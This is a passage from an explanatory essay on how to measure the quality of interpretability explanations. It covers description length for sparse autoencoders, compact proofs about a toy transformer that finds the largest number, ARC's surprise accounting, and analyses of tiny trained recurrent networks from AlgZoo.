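Counting bits also doesn't measure whether an addition makes sense. Adding "or weekdays" to the explanation of a feature for months adds as many bits as "or languages", although the feature might well cover other calendar words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a separate measure of how ad hoc an added hypothesis H is, adapted from the philosopher Samuel Schindler: P(H) − P(H | E, B), where E is the original explanation and B is background knowledge. H is ad hoc if E and B make it less likely than it was by itself. However, a researcher is unlikely to have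 the probabilities needed to apply this measure to a feature.

More awkwardly, the definition measures fit to data the researcher has already seen. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi introduce the idea, they say that changing a hard-to-vary explanation should make it worse at predicting new observations, but the formula doesn't include them. Penalizing longer descriptions helps prevent overfitting, but the researcher still needs to test her description on new words. The result can also change as she collects more data. With 400 words and the same error rate, "or languages" would save 38 bits and be worth adding.

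The most important limitation is that being hard to vary is evidence that an explanation needs no minor repairs, but is little evidence about whether a much better one exists. The description in the last row of the table is that the feature is active on words capitalised in English but not in French. This covers months, weekdays and languages, and excludes the verb "march", which neither language capitalises. The description makes no mistakes and is 11.7 bits better than "months or weekdays". But the two descriptions have no words in common, and intermediate versions such as "months or French" are useless, so a researcher could keep trying small edits without finding the better one. Trying every five-word description would mean testing about 10¹⁵ of them. The better description also predicts that the feature will be active on "I", which nobody thinking about calendars would have tested. Similarly,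 astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could keep adjusting the planets' orbits, but no small adjustment would have put the Sun there instead.

### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose a dictionary size. Larger dictionaries tend to split features into finer ones, and researchers have found dozens of separate features for the letter P in different contexts. Some splits reveal a useful distinction, but the usual training penalty on feature strengths favours splitting even when they don't. For example, representing the activation (3, 4) with one feature for each number gives a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single feature pointing straight at (3, 4) reproduces it equally well with a penalty of 5. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that, with a wide enough dictionary, splitting can continue until every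 data point has its own feature.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who has the SAE's decoder. For each token, the sender has to say which features are active and how strong each one is, which takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

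where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active on a typical token, needs about 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits for each strength. Sending the model's 768 activations directly would take 5,376.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. They say it needs 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is much closer to what the ordinary SAE needs but still higher. This figure excludes the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which would be impossibly large. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the SAE, which reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance.

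A short description might still be as unreadable as a zip file, so they also require that people can understand each feature separately. An explanation of several features is then just their individual explanations combined.

Description length doesn't always favour splitting features. Suppose that properties A and B each occur on 10 per cent of tokens. An SAE could have one feature for each property, or three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average. But if A and B are independent, it needs 0.954 bits per token, compared with 0.938 for the two-feature version, so splitting makes the description longer. If A and B occur together on 8 per cent of tokens, the three-feature version needs only 0.685 bits, while the two-feature version still needs 0.938, so splitting makes the description shorter.

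Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They set a maximum reconstruction error, trained SAEs of various sizes that met it, rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as the error limit allowed, and calculated how many bits each SAE needed. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits. Very wide ones learned what looked like whole digits copied from the data. The SAE that needed the fewest bits was between these two, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is a sensible result, but digits are an easy case because people already know that they consist of strokes. The method also requires training many SAEs to keep one, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

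In their later paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that replacing sparsity with description length solved the problem of choosing a dictionary's size in a principled way. Most researchers don't seem to have adopted the solution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the size as a setting that researchers choose, distinct from the unknown number of features in the model. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which uses SAEs to study models that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations. It chooses 16 by weighing reconstruction against how many features are interpretable and how many are never active. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) tries to avoid training many SAEs by adding a training penalty for using a dictionary entry at all. It interprets the training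 objective as the sum of three description lengths.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used description length to question whether a feature should be a single direction. They grouped directions into blocks, so that one feature could cover a small region with several dimensions. Reconstruction improved whenever they made anything bigger, so they couldn't use it alone to choose the block size. Instead, they compared the total bits needed to encode which blocks are active, their values, the remaining error and the dictionary.

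Identifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than identifying which individual directions are active. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 40 active directions out of 4,000 takes about 319. But larger blocks need more numbers to describe the activity inside them. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, the total description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks used about three on average.

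Fel and colleagues then revisited the curve-detecting neurons in an older vision model, InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had described separate neurons, and later separate SAE features, for curves at different angles. A single block covered every angle, and Fel and colleagues describe the neurons as reading different parts of one continuous representation. This account is more unified than the old one, and it explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. But description length measures only how well the blocks summarise activations. Showing that later layers use a block as a unit would require interventions.

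### Falsifiability in practice

A claim can be falsifiable in principle while nobody knows what result would make its authors give it up. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims need to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can rely on them to judge a model. By reproducible, they mean that a method finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and on different kinds of input. By predictive, they mean that it can anticipate how the model will behave in new conditions. They rate four families of methods:

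| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and bases its answer on them. An expert can correct a predicted concept and see whether the answer improves, which makes the explanation falsifiable, but the concepts often don't transfer to other tasks. Explanations based on attention usually show which words a model attended to without making a claim that an experiment could refute. Probing trains a separate classifier to read a property from the activations.

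SAEs do badly on reproducibility because the features they find depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which an SAE trained on chat conversations found a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi had given SAEs full marks for falsifiability. Lee and colleagues are stricter because they also ask whether intervening on a feature has the same effect each time and whether anyone has said what would count as failure.

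Suppose a translation model is trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish could represent "doctor" or "man". No sentence from that data could show which, but a sentence about a female doctor could. The answer matters because a model that uses "doctor" to choose a gender is biased, while one that uses "man" is translating correctly.

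### Thresholds set in advance

Researchers can make failure clearer by choosing a pass mark before they see the results. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this in a preprint written alone as an independent researcher. The main test case was a transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets of three types. McCann set four thresholds for a written specification of the model:

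- the specification's output probabilities must differ from the model's by less than 0.0001, on a standard measure called KL divergence
- the mean squared difference between their weights must be below 0.001 in every part of the network
- predicted and measured effects of patching must have a correlation above 0.99
- predicted and measured effects of ablation must also have a correlation above 0.99

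McCann says that only the behavioural test was a real test for the original model. The specification was a tidied and annotated copy of the trained network, so its weights matched automatically. The method that predicted the patching and ablation effects was mathematically bound to agree with the measurements. The model failed the behavioural test, with a difference 1.74 times the limit.

McCann originally planned to use a different prediction method, which gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs, far below 0.99. There was a good technical reason for the change, but it meant the test could no longer fail. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance how they will calculate the number, as well as what threshold it must meet. Even a correlation of 0.99 can occur when every predicted effect is ten times too small.

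The thresholds were more useful when McCann compared the specification with copies of the model from other training runs, and the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann attributed the drop to the copies doing the same computation in rotated coordinates. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, an SAE trained on one copy worked almost as well on another. The same was true of nine small Pythia language models. With a vaguer standard, McCann might have described the copies as broadly similar and stopped there. Other researchers should still replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

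### Continuous review

People may find problems with a claim after publication, even if it passed a good test. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where researchers could keep reviewing published work. They point out that useful corrections often appear in forum comments, social media threads and private messages, where later readers may never find them. The platform would collect failed replications, small extensions and criticisms of individual plots. It would also record which claims depend on which assumptions, so that people following a claim would be warned if one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

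In a hypothetical example, auditors check a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study reports that patching certain parts of the model raises the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors calculate the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several of those parts have no effect or the opposite effect. The study's prompts and baselines were sound, but its main conclusion was wrong because of the measure it used.

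Lan and colleagues also respond to possible objections to standards. Even if a method only needs to work in practice, for example by steering a model successfully, they argue that people still need to agree on what successful steering is and test it under realistic conditions. They answer the worries that standards would discourage new ideas, or that some judgements are too difficult to standardise, by saying that the guidelines would be minimal, open to revision and clear about uncertainty. To the objection that the field is too young or changes too quickly, they reply that they expect general techniques such as activation patching to last, and that they think the field's results would be harder to organise later.

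These answers are reasonable, but they don't settle whether enough people would take part. Lan and colleagues admit that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and they hope that public records of reviews and partial contributions would help researchers' careers. They have not yet recruited the users the platform would need.

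## Measuring an explanation by proof length and by surprise

Compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated highest, are based on the idea that a researcher who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Gross and colleagues tried this on a model small enough that they could also check every input.

### Proofs about a model that finds the largest number

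The model takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and is meant to output the largest. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

They began with an ordinary explanation. From the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. It then copies what it attends to, which raises that number's logit. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers set to zero the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy changed only from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. The explanation also suggests which inputs are hard. In the sequence 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 gets only about 53 per cent of the attention because the rest is spread over three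 62s.

Each proof shows that the model's accuracy is at least some number b. It consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design, and a record of that calculation on one model's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

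The two extreme proofs need no understanding of the model. A null proof states that accuracy is at least zero, which takes no work. A brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

The "cubic" proof uses part of the explanation. It gets its name because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position. Take the sequence 5, 20, 40, 31. The answer is 40, and the 5 and the 20 are distractions. Since the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, a mixture of two distractions can't do more harm than the worse one alone. So if the model is right on every sequence made from 40, a final 31 and only one of the two distractions, it is also right on the original sequence. Gross and colleagues therefore had to check only sequences with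 at most three different numbers, and they assumed the least favourable order for each. The proof took about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95.31 per cent.

Their "sub-cubic" proofs are shorter still. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so the proofs can treat all sufficiently small numbers as a single case.

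| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many numbers would remain to be found by observation if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so all 64 logits on each of the 16.8 million sequences would still have to be observed.

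Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained but gave weaker guarantees. Some proofs assume that attention scores follow a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same type, models that fitted this pattern more closely got stronger guarantees. This is decent evidence that more faithful explanations give stronger guarantees, though only for one toy task.

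The proofs in the last two rows of the table rest on the same explanation and are about the same length, but one guarantees twice as much accuracy because it uses better algebra. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof.

### Why unexplained parts weaken the guarantee

A proof has to hold whatever the unexplained parts of a model do, so it must assume they take the most harmful values it hasn't ruled out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. The proof can't use mean ablation, which replaces those parts with their averages.

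Suppose two parts of a model contribute to the right answer's logit. When the last number is even, the first part adds 10 and the second adds nothing. When it is odd, the first adds nothing and the second adds 10. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately guarantees only zero, because it assumes that the last number is odd for the first part and even for the second. The algebraic trick in the table corrects some errors of this kind. For each value of the shared number, it moves the average contribution of one part into the calculation for the other before taking the worst case. In this example it recovers the full 10.

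The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The model's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Removing the main pattern from each matrix left a small remainder that looked like noise. *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides, compares several ways to bound the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the remainders' product. The exact figure is about 1.8. One method that takes little compute gives 2.0, another that takes even less gives 5.7, and a method that assumes the worst case at each multiplication gives 97. A proof that uses this last kind of bound gives a practically worthless guarantee.

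This model has only one layer. In a deeper network, errors would have many more chances to combine, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why they don't build up. If so, someone could understand everything important about a network and still be unable to write a short proof. They also report that their proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the model, and that they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

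A proof's length and the strength of its guarantee are also measured in different units. The cubic proof guarantees 25 percentage points more than the best sub-cubic one but is 16 times as long, and the method doesn't determine which contains the better explanation.

### Assuming no structure until somebody points it out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, funded the work on compact proofs. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton welcomes the finding that shorter proofs explain more, but argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour. That often means proving that some structure is absent, which is notoriously difficult. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally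 often in π.

It is reasonable to expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because we know of no pattern in the digits and so treat them as random. Hilton calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. The reasoner assumes there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out, makes the best estimate on that basis, and revises it when somebody points out more. Researchers who study circuits already do this informally. If they find that one curve-detecting neuron excites a later one, they assume that no third neuron cancels the effect unless they have found one.

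The idea goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which proposed treating two quantities as independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. The paper left open the problem of finding a formal system for checking such arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also requires that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates will be too low, it should already have raised them.

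ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) doesn't allow an estimate to extend a pattern from tested inputs to untested ones without an explanation. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but someone runs it on 100 of its 1,024 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary statistician would estimate an average of about 1. ARC wants the estimate to be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nobody has given a reason why the other 924 inputs should behave like the first 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimate may rise to 1 only when it takes that explanation into account. This seems a perverse way to get an accurate estimate, but it prevents anyone from presenting a regularity in the results as an explanation of it.

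ARC also doesn't require people to be able to read its explanations. An explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it. Bushnaq, by contrast, asked for a program that he could write himself.

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the approach to a version of the largest-number model that reads ten different numbers. It has about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, far too many for a brute-force proof. Wu summarised each uncertain quantity by ten equally likely values and combined the quantities step by step. In a simpler example with two values each, if X is 1 or 3 and Y is 0 or 4, the possible sums are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Treating X and Y as independent makes all four equally likely, and averaging them in pairs gives 2 and 6 as the new summary. But if X is 1 exactly when Y is 0, the only possible sums are 1 and 7, and pointing this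 out will change the estimate.

Wu estimated that the model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the measured figure was 0.99990. A method that always returned 1 would also have been very close, so he damaged copies of the model by adding random noise to their weights. On 100 of these, his estimates followed the measured accuracy reasonably well but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. They were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees had been for the four-number model, but unlike a valid proof's guarantee, they could be higher than the true accuracy.

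Networks with random weights should suit this approach best, because they contain no trained structure for it to miss. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers of such a network instead of running it on individual inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than averaging over random inputs at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many operations for the same accuracy. ARC acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method depends on the weights being random and still has to be adapted to trained networks.

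### Total surprise

To compare heuristic explanations, Hilton measures how surprising a behaviour remains once someone has the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one head from a fair coin is 1 bit and ten heads in a row are 10 bits. His formula has two terms:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term measures how much the explanation must assume about the network beyond what has already been explained. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is if the explanation is correct. The two terms roughly correspond to proof length and strength of guarantee, but both are in bits, so a researcher can add them. Hilton compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that balances how well a model fits against how many parameters it has.

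He demonstrates the method on a circuit with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. In the top half, seven AND or OR gates combine the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value is left. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Some wires have NOT gates, which swap TRUE and FALSE. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

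| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

**No explanation.** Without any information about the circuit, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely on each input, so each TRUE has a surprise of 1 bit. The total is 256 bits.

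**The final gate.** Specifying that the final gate is OR takes 1 bit, because it could just as well have been AND. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, so it outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Each TRUE now has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, and the total for all 256 is 106.25 bits. This explanation makes the behaviour more likely but doesn't prove that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

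**The NOT gates.** Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which gives 15 pairs, including the two wires into the final gate. In each of the eight pairs that carry the original inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, both wires have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits.

It means that matching gates in the first layer receive opposite values. Their outputs are also opposite if one gate is AND and the other is OR, but the correlation disappears if both are the same kind. The explanation does not yet specify which gates are AND and which are OR, so it gives each case a probability of one half. The correlation therefore halves at every layer, from −1 to −0.5, then −0.25, and then −0.125 at the inputs to the final gate. The two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, so the probability that both are FALSE falls from 25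 to 21.875 per cent. The final gate then outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or 91.17 bits.

Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so noticing this takes 7 bits. By one of De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Combined with the pattern of NOT gates, this means that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. For any input, one of the two outputs is TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. This leaves no surprise, and the explanation is now also a proof.

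The pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits to state and saved 15.08, so by itself it was hardly worth including. But the last step depends on it. Without it, somebody who noticed the pattern of AND and OR gates wouldn't have known whether matching gates receive the same or opposite values. Stating the AND and OR pattern would then have taken 7 bits and saved nothing, for a total of 114.25. This measure has the same weakness as hardness to vary, because a researcher who added one pattern at a time and kept only clear improvements could easily have stopped at about 107 bits.

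### When to stop looking

Hilton could be fairly sure that 23 bits was the minimum because he had built the circuit. He chose the gates in the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. Only one in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) random circuits of this shape would match the pattern in the explanation, so his design amounts to 23 bits of optimisation.

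In general, if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the total is 107 bits but selection accounts for only 23, the other 84 bits would have to be luck, and the odds against that are 2⁸⁴ to one. So a researcher who knew how strongly the circuit had been selected could tell that a much better explanation existed without knowing what it was. She couldn't learn this from reconstruction error, faithfulness scores or hardness to vary.

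A match doesn't prove that the search is over because, as Hilton says, a further pattern could have arisen by chance. The larger problem is that nobody knows exactly how much optimisation went into a trained network. ARC's *AlgoZoo* (2026), which scores tiny trained networks in this way, points out that the number of bits in the weights is an upper limit, but that limit can be far too high. A network with a million 16-bit weights has a limit of 16 million bits, and an explanation could fall well below that while missing most of the network's structure.

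An accurate estimate can also come from a poor explanation. Wu hadn't added up the surprise in his estimate for the largest-number model, but he strongly suspected the total exceeded the number of bits of optimisation.

The rule also shows when a lookup table, meaning a list of inputs and outputs, is a reasonable explanation of a network's behaviour. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 facts that follow no pattern, and each answer is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. A table of the facts takes 10 bits for each, or 10,000 bits in total. Training had to put about the same number of bits into the weights to store the facts, so the table is a good enough explanation.

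Now suppose the network gives the past tenses of 1,000 verbs, again with 1,024 possibilities for each, and 900 of the verbs just add "-ed". A rule might take 100 bits to state. Each exception takes about 10 bits to identify the verb and 10 to give its past tense, so the 100 exceptions take about 2,000. If the network uses the rule, this explanation takes about 2,100 bits in total, and the table is no longer good enough. But if the network has stored all 1,000 past tenses separately, the rule describes English verbs rather than how the network produces their past tenses.

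Anyone could check the circuit on all 256 possible inputs and know exactly what needed explaining. For a large model, researchers can check only a sample of inputs. Hilton suggests looking for the best explanation of the sample and then working out what it implies about other inputs. In his example, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one for someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99 per cent of the time. They could then infer from it that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

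All this assumes that a behaviour too surprising to be luck must have a structural reason, a conjecture ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and a co-author (2025) suggest a test case for a formal version of the principle: certain wide random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

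### The choice of reference class

Noticing the final OR gate takes only 1 bit because Hilton considered only AND and OR gates and treated them as equally likely. He calls such a set of possibilities, with their probabilities, a reference class. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if all were equally likely, identifying one would take 4 bits. The second explanation's total would then rise from 107.25 to 110.25 bits. The last explanation's total would rise from 23 to 47 bits, with 4 for the final gate, 15 for the NOT gates and 28 for the seven matching pairs.

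The last explanation would still be by far the best. The stopping rule also works after this change, as long as the researcher measures the optimisation against the same reference class. But she has to choose that class before doing either calculation, and there is no obvious choice for a trained network. Ordinary structure may look astonishing if every weight in the class is random, and an attention head that copies names will look unremarkable if the class already includes such heads.

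Hilton conceded that his choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary. He said this was one obstacle to making surprise accounting formal, and that ARC hadn't solved it. He would like explanations to be able to combine several reference classes, or to use subjective ones that don't correspond to precise probabilities. That would make the method more flexible, but it would also give researchers more freedom to choose a class that favours their explanation.

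Another reader thought surprise accounting sounded like minimum description length, the principle used to choose dictionary size for sparse autoencoders. Hilton agreed that the motivation is the same, but said the two methods solve different problems. Minimum description length chooses a model for a set of data. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, it would choose a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit is the simplest account of the data, but it doesn't explain why Hilton's much more complicated circuit behaves the same way.

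ARC still has no settled way to write down the structure that an explanation describes. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, guesses that the answer will involve some form of compression. Kolmogorov complexity isn't enough, because a long random string scores very high even though "it's random" covers everything worth knowing about it. A related measure, sophistication, is meant to count only the structure. Roughly, it is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. He says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

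## How much of a tiny trained network has been explained

Hilton knew the best explanation of his circuit because he had built it. In January 2026 he and his colleagues released AlgZoo, a collection of small networks produced by ordinary training, so nobody knew in advance how they worked. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple algorithmic tasks. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, meaning that the explanation's total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. It failed to reach that level of understanding for the next network it worked on seriously, which has 432 parameters.

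These models read a sequence of n numbers and have to give the position of the second-largest. For 4, 7, 5, 2 the right answer is the third position, where the 5 is. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at every step:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ), for t = 0 to n − 1

logits = W_oh hₙ

Here xₜ is the number the model reads at step t, and hₜ holds one activation for each of its d hidden neurons. The highest of the n logits gives the answer. W_hi, W_hh and W_oh contain d, d² and nd weights, respectively. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

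### Ten parameters

The smallest model ARC describes has two hidden neurons and takes two numbers as input, so it has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. Its task is to identify the smaller number, and it gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

It is easiest to start with a perfect version, which ARC wrote by hand after analysing the trained one (semicolons separate the rows):

W_hi = (1; −1)

W_hh = (−1, 1; 1, −1)

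W_oh = (1, −1; −1, 1)

If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the hidden neurons hold (3, 0) after the first step and (2, 0) after the second. The logits are 2 and −2, so the model picks the first position, where the 3 is. For any two numbers x₀ and x₁, the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so this version is always right.

The trained model has the same pattern of signs, but its weights aren't so neatly matched. ARC looked at Δ, the second logit minus the first, which should be positive when x₀ is the larger number. A ReLU neuron is either off or linear, so the plane of possible inputs divides into wedge-shaped regions, six in this case. Within each region

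Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Four of the regions lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and Δ has the right sign everywhere in them. The line runs through the other two. In those regions the model changes its answer where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, so it is perfect only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

This small mismatch predicts the error rate. It tilts the model's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions, so the model is wrong in two slices that together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is 2π radians, and a pair of normally distributed numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction. The predicted error rate is therefore 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

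ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four regions away from the line
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits, and hardly any surprise is left over because the calculation is essentially exact. The 4 bits look unnecessary, and leaving them out would reduce the total to about 36. In those four regions only one neuron is active at the end, so the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one weight in W_hh, and ARC had already checked whether that weight was larger than 1.

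ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation that selected the model, because it probably took optimisation to make the coefficients nearly equal. That is a judgement, but most of the surprise comes from the property that accuracy is most sensitive to, so it's hard to see what a much better explanation would be.

### Why checking every region stops working

The analysis of the ten-parameter model is close to brute force. ARC did a little work to reduce the number of checks, then went through the regions one by one. ARC accepts this as full understanding of a model with six regions but wouldn't for a much deeper model, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

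Each check adds surprise, and the total can exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is an upper limit on optimisation. If each weight of the 432-parameter model takes 32 bits, the limit is 13,824 bits, while a one-bit check in each of 20,000 regions would total 20,000. The list of checks could be correct, but it would present thousands of facts as separate coincidences when a few features of the weights presumably produced them all. The checks would also take more computation than running the model on random inputs.

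The 32-parameter model, which has four hidden neurons and reads three numbers, is too deep for ARC to accept a region-by-region account of it. The model is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several similar regions with one calculation. This gave two estimates of the accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and so need different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model too, though it is less sure. It also used the analysis to write a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

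### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. ARC abandoned the analysis of regions for this model and looked for neurons whose activations have a recognisable meaning. It found five neurons that depend almost entirely on one another and on the latest number.

Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. If x is the new number, their weights are close to

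new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Neuron 2 therefore holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. The other three neurons build on these two. The table shows what each holds after the model has read 4, 7, 5, 2, if we treat the approximate weights as exact.

| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
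|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest | 7 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds all earlier ones | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 5 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the second-latest number | 5 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the third-latest number | 3 |

If no number has been positive, 0 counts as the largest. Leaving out the 5 makes no difference, so neurons 6 and 7 give the same result. Leaving out the 7 lowers the result from 5 to 3, which shows that 7 was the largest number and that the next largest is 3 + 2 = 5.

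ARC extended this idea into a handmade model that computes all ten "leave-one-out" maximums and is 99 per cent accurate, better than the trained one. This proves that a recurrent network of this type can do the task well using such features, but not that the trained network does it that way. The handmade model needs 22 hidden neurons and therefore 726 parameters, so the trained network is too small to contain an exact copy.

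ARC gives three reasons why its explanation is incomplete. Its method relied on the five neurons having few strong connections, and most of the remaining eleven are densely connected. ARC has not matched most of the trained model's neurons to neurons in the handmade model. It also ignored the errors from treating a weight of roughly 1 as exactly 1, and these errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. More fundamentally, ARC couldn't use what it had learned to calculate that the model should be right about 95 per cent of the time.

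### What readers added

Two readers of the post on LessWrong took up the challenge. One of them described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a single formula, which appears in the comments on ARC's post. The signal each neuron receives from the previous hidden state is approximately

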